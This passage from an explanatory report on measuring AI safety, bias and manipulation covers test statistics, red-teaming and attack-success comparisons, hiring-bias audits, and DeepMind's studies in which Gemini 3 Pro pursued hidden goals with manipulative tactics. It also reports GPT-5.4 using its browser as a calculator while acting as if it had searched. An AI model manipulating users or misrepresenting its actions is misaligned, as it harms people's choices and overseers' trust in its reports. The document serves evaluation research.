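These calculations depend on the number of independent trials, which is often smaller than the number of prompts. Test designers tend to write a few templates and then vary the details. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds less information than an independent prompt would.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of prompts in each group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose a 520-prompt test has 20 templates with 26 versions each, and *ρ* is only 0.1. The design effect is 3.5, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 149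 independent ones. As a rough guide, the upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.57% to 2%.

The size of this problem varies. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked its own set of 200 harmful queries and found that 38 were near-copies of others, leaving 162 effective queries. A margin of error based on 200 would therefore be too narrow by a factor of 1.11. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in four sets of security prompts, where standard methods overstated the number of independent prompts by 1.3 to 5.6 times.

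Near-duplicates are still useful for finding failures. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) put each request to several models in five equivalent wordings. On average, one wording exposed 53% of the unsafe behaviour that all five revealed, and three wordings exposed 85%. Testers should therefore try several wordings but count them as one request when they calculate an upper bound.

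Repeated answers to the same prompt cause similar confusion. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but Anthropic sampled five answers to each one. Each of the four prompts could have produced one to five harmful answers, so the share of harmful answers could be between 0.24% and 1.2%. Readers can't work out the exact share from the report, though it matters more to users than the share of prompts because users receive individual answers.

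Testing each prompt only once has the opposite drawback, since it can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

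Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such rare failures with fewer answers. They made a less safe version of the model, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 answers, they could estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing with 500 answers would miss a fault that rare 95% of the time. Developers can alter their model this way, so they can measure rarer failures with the same number of answers than customers, who can only send it requests.

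Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, then predicted the worst case in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method would give useful warning, but it assumes the larger set contains the same kinds of prompts as the small one.

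### When two success rates can be compared

Companies often compare attack success rates, the share of adversarial attempts that the grader counts as producing bad behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that this makes sense only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each rate measures its quantity accurately. More data can't fix a comparison that fails either condition.

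One of its examples is a published study that compared two methods of attacking the same model. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, and concluded that the first method was more effective. But that method had 392 tries at each request, and the researchers kept the most promising answer, while the other method was judged on a single answer. If each try has only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The gap might therefore reflect the number of tries more than the quality of the attack.

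The same thing can happen when a company compares two versions of its model. If testers had 50 tries at each request with the old version and five with the new one, the success rate would probably fall even if the model had not changed.

Poorly chosen prompts can make a measurement inaccurate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined ten requests about political activities that another study had treated as harmful. Complying with only one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe mainly because the test was poor.

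Graders can also make equally safe models look different. Suppose two models each fail on half of requests, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. With one model, it catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the safe answers, so the reported failure rate is 46%. With the other, it catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 30% of the safe answers, so the reported rate is 60%. Testers can detect this only by checking the grader separately on each model.

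In a clean run the grader has flagged nothing, so the only errors it can have made are missed failures. If it catches half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. After 520 clean requests, that bound would be about 1.1%, which allows more than 11,000 failures in a million conversations.

### Test inputs that don't resemble real use

Even a large test with a perfect grader puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for requests like those in the test. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot on 520 requests in English and finds no failures, but a fifth of its customers write in Polish. The test gives an upper bound of 0.57% for the English conversations but none for the Polish ones, where the chatbot could fail every time. Across all customers, the highest harm rate consistent with the test is about 20.5%.

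Kaur argues more generally that a model's failures could all lie among requests that are rare in the test and common in use. Without some reason to think that the test resembles use, a clean result puts no limit on failures in use, whatever the sample size.

Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 for similarity to one another and less than 0.06 for similarity to the real requests, where higher scores mean closer wording or meaning. But the real requests came mostly from ordinary users. The benchmarks might resemble the requests of people who set out to misuse a chatbot, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to test this.

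Developers often choose unusual inputs for their tests. OpenAI built the main content-safety test in its GPT-5.4 Thinking system card around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's own data to compare results on such difficult prompts with real use. On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time and disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time. In real use, disallowed sexual content was more common than disallowed violent content, appearing in about 110 replies per 100,000 compared with about 14. No single conversion factor would therefore turn the test scores into rates of harm in use.

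The difficult prompts also poorly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The difficult prompts predicted the right direction in only seven. For extremist content, four models in a row had a clean result, while the rate in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

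Their alternative was to replay real conversations between users and an older model, removing the last reply and having the new model write a replacement. This predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases, but its predictions can still be far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and it did so 21 times as often as predicted from the replayed conversations. The method also can't be expected to reveal very rare failures, because a sample of a million conversations will probably not include a failure that happens once in 10 million.

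Williams and colleagues also reported a clean result with unusual care. They checked about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of new misbehaviour at about 1 in 233,000, but only if their check detected every instance. They assumed that it would detect a new kind of misbehaviour once it had appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This gives a bound of about 1 in 35,000, which is nearly seven times higher but more believable because readers can see the assumptions behind it.

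### What a report should give

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each type of harm. Most entries use information a developer already has when it runs a test. In nine model reports developers published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine reports gave enough information to correct for similarity between prompts.

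A customer can learn a lot from a shorter list. The report should state what counted as one trial, how many independent trials there were, how many failed, how often the grader misses failures, and how the testers chose their inputs. What the company can then claim depends on the design of the test:

| Design | Further information needed | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run on fixed prompts | Number of answers per prompt, and how similar the prompts are | The harm rate on prompts like these is probably below about 3/*n* |
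| Clean run on a random sample of real requests | When the requests were made, and which users the sample left out | The harm rate in similar use is probably below about 3/*n* |
| Two versions tested on fresh prompts with equal effort | Failures and trials for each version, and the grader's accuracy on each | The harm rate fell, by an amount within a stated range |
| Clean red-team campaign | Number of separate campaigns, and how often such teams report the fault in models with and without it | The result favours an acceptable model by stated odds |
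| Second run of prompts that failed before | Number of repeat tries | The model now handles these prompts better |
| One reproducible failure | The conditions in which it occurs | The model can fail in this way |

A company with 520 clean results could therefore write, "We found no failures in 520 independent requests, so we are 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.6% of similar requests." A customer can use this statement to estimate how many failures to plan for, which they couldn't do with "our model passed every test".

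## Can tests show that a model is less biased?

Bias is usually a difference between groups that shows only across many outputs. Anyone can see from a single reply that a chatbot has revealed a patient's address, but if a hiring tool rejects Maria, nobody can tell from that rejection whether it would have recommended Mario with the same CV. Even if it did recommend Mario, the cause could be chance. A search for shocking examples can therefore miss a model that never writes anything offensive but recommends men slightly more often than women.

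*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes without stating their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They sent each prompt to the generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. Fifty images can show a pattern that a single picture of a male boss with a female secretary can't. The paper prints four of the images and gives no percentages, so readers can't tell how strong the pattern was.

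Fifty images are enough to detect a strong stereotype. If 40 of the 50 bosses were men, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which rules out an even split. But 50 images are too few to measure a modest improvement, such as a cut in the share of male bosses from 80% to 70%. A developer would need about 290 images from each version of the model to have a good chance of detecting that change. It would also have to decide what share to aim for, since some people would want an even split and others the real proportion of men among managers.

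### A search for stereotypes in nine countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a much larger search in November 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They agreed beforehand on the three kinds of bias that most concerned them in each country. South Korea's list included physical appearance and India's included caste, which a test written for American users might well omit.

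The testers posed as ordinary users and earned more points for drawing out bias with a single prompt. Trained annotators then decided which of the flagged responses were biased. More than 300 people took part in an online round the following month.

| Round | Responses that testers flagged | Responses that annotators accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
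| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

In the in-person rounds, one prompt was enough in 86% of the accepted cases, which is good evidence that ordinary requests can produce stereotypes. But the percentages in the table leave out every response that the testers did not flag, so they are not rates of bias. A tester who flagged only blatant cases would have a higher share accepted than one who also flagged doubtful cases, even if the model treated both alike. IMDA also warns that the testers' language skills may explain part of the gap between English and the regional languages.

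One of the accepted responses shows that a single output can be hard to judge. A tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which the tester flagged as a racial stereotype about vice. But a model that assigned one name from each group at random would produce the same combination one time in six. To test for the stereotype, testers would need to repeat the request many times and see whether that combination appeared more often than chance would predict.

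Some testers also asked the model which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspects the model may have picked whichever group came first in the question, and suggests reversing the order to check.

The testers sent different prompts to different models, so the results of the 2024 exercise can't be used to rank the models or as a baseline for later versions. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next challenge, which had more than 80 participants from 14 countries. It didn't provide a bias baseline either, because it tested for data leakage. The 2024 exercise was most useful for discovering which stereotypes to measure, and IMDA plans to build benchmarks from the results.

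### How many applications does a paired test need?

A paired test can measure a difference that can't be seen in any single output. For example, a hiring tool might recommend 60% of men and 57% of women with equally good CVs. If 100,000 such women apply, about 3,000 fewer of them are recommended than would be at the men's rate.

To detect this gap with separate applications for men and women, a tester needs approximately

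*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43] / 0.03²

or about 4,200 applications per group. This is the formula for comparing two harm rates, except that 1.96 replaces 1.645 because the tool might favour either group. The test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and a 5% chance of reporting a gap in one direction or the other when none exists.

Most of those applications are needed because the applicants differ in experience and education, which hides the small effect of gender. A tester can remove these differences by using each application twice and changing only the name. The number of pairs needed then depends mainly on how often the change of name alters the recommendation:

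| Share of pairs in which the recommendation changes | Pairs needed to detect a 3-point gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 430 |
| 10% | About 870 |
| 20% | About 1,740 |

If the recommendation changes in 10% of pairs, a 3-point gap means that the tool recommends only the man in 65 of every 1,000 pairs and only the woman in 35. A red-teamer could therefore collect 35 cases in which the tool seemed to discriminate against men. They would have to count the cases on both sides to learn that the tool favours men overall.

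Showing that a new version is less biased takes far more evidence. Suppose the gap has halved from 3 points to 1.5, and the recommendation still changes in 10% of pairs. The tester must detect a difference half as large, which takes four times as many pairs. Both versions' gaps are also uncertain, which doubles that number. The tester therefore needs about 7,000 pairs for each version, if the two versions are tested on separate pairs.

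A name can suggest a person's age or social class as well as gender or race, so a test that compares one man's name with one woman's name may measure the effect of age or class instead of gender. Testers should use many names for each group and check whether the gap appears across most of them.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. These audits usually compare outcomes for different groups of real applicants, rather than testing the tool on identical CVs with different names.

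The main measure is the impact ratio, which the city's rules define as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. A similar ratio applies to tools that give scores. The law sets no minimum, but American employers often use the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

The rules include a sample table, also on American Legal Publishing's site, in which the tool selects 215 of 412 white men, or 52.2%. The figures for two of the other groups show a weakness of the ratio:

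| Group in the sample table | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Only the 17 women have a ratio below four-fifths, but if the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as theirs more than a third of the time. The Black men's ratio is just above the threshold, yet chance would produce a gap like theirs only about once in 70 tests. The four-fifths rule therefore flags the women's gap but not the Black men's, for which the evidence is stronger. An audit should report group sizes and margins of error alongside the ratios.

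Missing data can also change the result. The sample calculation leaves out 250 people, about one in eleven of those the tool assessed, because their sex, race or ethnicity was unknown. In an extreme case, if 60 of them were Black men and the tool selected none of those 60, the ratio for Black men would fall from 0.81 to 0.64.

An impact ratio also measures something different from a paired test. The ratio may be low because the groups' qualifications differ, or because the tool relies on a requirement that has little to do with the job. A paired test that changes only the name on a CV would miss that kind of unfair requirement, since both versions would meet it or both would fail it. It would be better to run both tests.

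Few employers have published audits. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported on a study that found 18 of 391 employers complying. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may therefore be breaking the law or may have concluded that it doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* (2024) finds that this discretion makes it harder to hold employers to account, and that the published material is of limited use to jobseekers because it is hard to find and understand. There are too few audits to show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

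Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency's enforcement of the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75% of test calls about the law were misrouted. The agency had received only two complaints in that time. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the agency found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

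The agency agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, WilmerHale told businesses in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general. That could lead to more audits, but an employer with a very low impact ratio can still satisfy the law as long as it publishes the figure.

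### Two definitions of political neutrality

Most people agree that an applicant's name should make no difference in hiring. They disagree much more about what a neutral political answer looks like, so a company has to choose a definition before it can measure political bias.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A model grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

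The highest bias scores for OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. The score also reflects how serious each fault is, so a 30% lower score does not mean 30% fewer biased answers. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions drew more bias than charged conservative ones.

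OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. The sample included every kind of conversation, and most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If 1% of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias. A voter comparing two candidates' policies would care more about the rate among political responses.

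The test assumes that OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, defines objectivity correctly. Staff wrote reference answers to illustrate that standard and used them to check the grader, GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models tested. The questions were in American English, although OpenAI says early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear in other regions.

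Anthropic chose a different definition of bias for its November 2025 test, which used 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics. Each pair asked for similar help from opposing political positions, such as an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. The main score measured how well the model met Anthropic's goal of treating both sides equally. Anthropic separately measured how often the model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused.

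| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The models ran under different conditions. The Claude models had a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, Grok and Llama had their own system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the result. The table is still good evidence that Llama 4 was less even-handed than the leaders, but the 5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might be partly due to Claude's system prompt.

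Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader, so it checked the grades with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs in a subsample, but because most pairs passed, the two would often agree by chance. If both graders passed 90% of the pairs, roughly the average score in the table, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, would be about 0.56, indicating moderate agreement. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time, so using people instead might not have produced more consistent scores.

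Anthropic's definition assumes that opposing sides deserve equal treatment, which is reasonable for disputes about values but less so for disputes about facts. Suppose a user asks for one essay arguing that crime has risen and another arguing that it has fallen, and the statistics clearly show a fall. A model that adds a correction only to the first essay could lose marks for being accurate. OpenAI's test penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so it too depends on someone's judgement about which viewpoints are legitimate.

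A third approach is to ask users. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious topics. This measure doesn't rely on a company's definition, but it assumes that an answer is neutral if people see it as neutral. A model could score well on one of these measures and badly on the others, and the federal government's neutrality rule doesn't settle which one a vendor should use.

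### When a good score doesn't carry over

Developers have often measured bias with short, artificial questions that few users would ask. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such tests predict bias in realistic tasks. One artificial test gave models an occupation followed by "is" and measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to come next. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. All of them covered the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

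The study used three measures. *Neutrality* is the average distance from an even split between men and women, *skew* is the average tendency to choose men, and *stereotype* is the tendency to match each job's usual gender. These can give very different scores to the same stories:

| Main characters in the stories | Neutrality score | Skew score | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the 20 male-majority jobs, women in the other 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
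| Men in all 40 jobs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half men and half women in every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero is the best score on all three measures. If a developer reported only skew, a model that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man could get a perfect score.

Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three artificial tests. Lum and colleagues compared the models on three realistic tasks, using three measures for each, and the middle one was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons. Picking a model at random each time would have identified the least biased one about three times. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still produce stereotyped language exercises.

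The study tested only seven models, all now old, and only for gender stereotypes about jobs. Newer models may behave differently, but a company that relies on an artificial test still needs to show that the test results predict how the model behaves in the product.

Realistic tasks can also give misleading results if they leave out details of the workplace. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with standard paired tests in which models decided whether to interview applicants. When instructed not to discriminate, the models showed almost no racial or gender bias. The researchers then kept those instructions but added text an employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page.

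The gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. Adding a description of Meta's culture, for example, raised the gap for the open model Mistral Small from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

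Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but it remained about as large when they removed that language. A tester who looked only for discrimination against Black applicants or women would have missed the gap, which is another reason to use a test that can detect gaps in either direction.

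Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not have solved the problem, since the models also favoured applicants who belonged to the alumni networks of historically Black colleges.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models internally. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found the direction in which these numbers differed most consistently between groups, then moved each activation to the midpoint along it:

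**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

Here **v** is the original activation, **u** is a direction of length one that tracks race or gender, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The formula changes only the activation's position along **u**. In the open models tested, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, usually below 1, but it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's activations, so most customers of commercial models couldn't use it themselves.

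The study's applications were not fully realistic because they usually lacked a detailed job description, and the study compared only Black with white applicants and men with women. It can't show how large the bias is in any employer's system today, or that newer models are biased in the same direction. But it does show that a model that appears unbiased in a developer's paired test may show bias once a customer adds ordinary business text.

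Tests based on names can also miss prejudice based on dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The newer models described Black people fairly positively when asked about them directly, but when judging speakers by dialect alone, they chose much more negative adjectives for speakers of African American English and matched them with less prestigious jobs.

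In hypothetical criminal trials, the models convicted about 69% of defendants who used African American English and 62% of those who used standard English. The researchers also found that training on human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer, could reduce open prejudice without reducing prejudice based on dialect. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the figures are out of date. But a developer that measures progress by asking a model its opinion of a group could still miss prejudice based on dialect.

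### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a realistic test with plenty of data can support opposite conclusions about bias, depending on the measure. For example, a tool might screen 1,000 applicants from each of two groups for jobs that require a particular licence. In group A, 500 applicants have a valid licence, compared with 300 in group B. The tool recommends 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are the same for each.

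| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 100 | 140 |
| All applicants recommended | 500 | 380 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

The tool is fair when measured by error rates, but its impact ratio is 380 / 500, or 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. An employer who learns that the tool's recommendations are less reliable for group B may start to trust those recommendations less.

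Making the tool more accurate can't remove the whole conflict. A perfect tool would recommend 500 applicants from group A and 300 from group B, for an even lower impact ratio of 0.6. Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that when groups differ in the share of people who qualify, an imperfect tool can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable recommendations. The right choice depends partly on why the groups differ. If group B has fewer licences because training schools turned its members away, a tool with equal error rates will reproduce that unfairness in hiring.

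The same change can therefore make a model less biased by one measure and more biased by another. The claim "less biased" is clear only if the company names the measure, the groups, the task and the language. Such a specific claim is also easier to defend, as the FTC's case against IntelliVision suggests.

### What a well-designed test can establish

A paired test changes only the name on an application, so it can show that the name caused a difference in treatment. Investigators who suspect a human manager of discrimination can rarely get evidence that good, because they can't ask the manager to judge the same applicant hundreds of times with no memory of earlier decisions.

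A test can also put an upper limit on how large a gap is likely to be. Suppose a company tests 870 pairs of CVs, the recommendation changes in 10% of them, and the tool recommends men 0.2 percentage points more often than women. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 points in women's favour to 2.3 points in men's. The company could then give employers a much more useful statement than "we found no bias": "In 870 pairs of English CVs for payroll jobs, changing a man's name to a woman's lowered the recommendation rate by 0.2 percentage points, and the true reduction is unlikely to exceed 2.3 points."

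The statement applies only to the system the company tested. An employer that adds a description of its culture to the tool's instructions should therefore run the pairs again with that text included.

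## Can tests show that a model is less manipulative?

Testers can detect bias by comparing a model's answers, but manipulation happens to a person, often over many conversations. A transcript can show that a shopping assistant falsely told a customer an offer would end at midnight, but not whether the customer believed this or would have bought the product anyway.

Researchers measure both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how far it changes what people believe or do. A grader can measure propensity by counting the tactics in transcripts. Measuring efficacy takes an experiment in which some people talk to the model and others don't, and researchers then compare the two groups' opinions and choices. Propensity tests are much cheaper, so developers would save money if they could use propensity to predict efficacy.

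### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both for Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their own company. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for example, American participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

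- **Told to manipulate.** Participants had at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Given only a goal.** The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to invent facts or deceive.
- **Cards.** Participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a model.

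Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

In the finance studies, 35% of people who read cards promoting a fund switched to it after initially preferring the other one. With the model, 62% switched when it had only a goal and 65% when it had instructions to manipulate. The study reports these results as odds ratios. With the manipulative model, 327 people switched and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of 3.44, where 1 would mean that the odds were the same for the model and the cards.

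| Outcome and condition | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, model told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Changed sides, model given only a goal | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Strengthened existing view, model told to manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| Strengthened existing view, model given only a goal | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Committed money, model told to manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
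| Committed money, model given only a goal | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

The model changed opinions more than actions. Of the six results for money, only the two in finance were clearly better than the cards.

The topic also made a large difference. On health, the model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it repetitive on health, and that the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually convincing. A developer that tested only health advice could have concluded that the model had little influence. Results for Indian participants also differed clearly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

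### Fewer tactics, similar influence

To measure propensity, the researchers had a grader model check every reply in the public policy studies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the effect on participants was almost the same. Among those who already leaned towards the model's position, 56% came to hold it much more strongly when the model was told to manipulate, and 55% when it had only a goal.

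A developer that cut manipulative tactics by more than two-thirds therefore couldn't conclude that its model now influences people less. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of an outcome, such as a bad investment, from the harm of the process, which disrespects a person's ability to reason even if the attempt fails. The cut would still be worth making because fewer tactics mean less process harm, but a company should specify that this is the harm it has reduced.

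The samples are consistent with the manipulative version having been anywhere from 4 percentage points less effective at strengthening views to 6 points more effective. The researchers counted tactics only in public policy, because they had not checked the grader on the other subjects. In health, instructions to manipulate raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, so tactics may matter more there.

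People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting its arguments, in which case guilt was not the reason they kept their beliefs.

The count of tactics is also uncertain. The grader was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a harder set. On a small sample of hard cases, its agreement with experts was slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15). A modest fall in the tactic rate might therefore come from a change in how the grader handles borderline replies.

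The rate also depends on who is talking to the model. When other models played the users, the rates rose to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only a goal. The rate fell to 1.9% when the model's task was to help the user decide, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot. A company that reports a low rate should say what instructions the model had and whether the users were real people.

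### How Google's safety framework uses the tests

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model's abilities are dangerous enough to need extra precautions. In the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so make severe harm more likely. The company still calls this level exploratory.

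An alert threshold below the critical level is meant to give early warning. If a model reaches it, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. Before releasing a model above the critical level, Google would normally have to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model has reached these levels. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to manipulate and when simply helping a user decide. But a study with 610 participants found no statistically significant rise in efficacy, so Google concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold. The report gives no figure for that threshold, so readers can't check how close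 the model came to it.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, object that the study was too small. They note that the average odds of changing sides more than doubled from the older model to the newer one, but with very wide margins of error. If 200 people who initially disagreed had talked to each model, for example, the share who changed sides would have had to rise by about 14 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

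The objection is sound, because failing to find a difference in a small study is weak evidence that there is none. Kowal and colleagues also think it most likely that the newer model is more persuasive. The averages point in that direction, but their margins of error are so wide that they are weak evidence too. The later study by Akbulut and colleagues was much larger, but it tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it couldn't compare the two models.

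### Willingness to argue for harm

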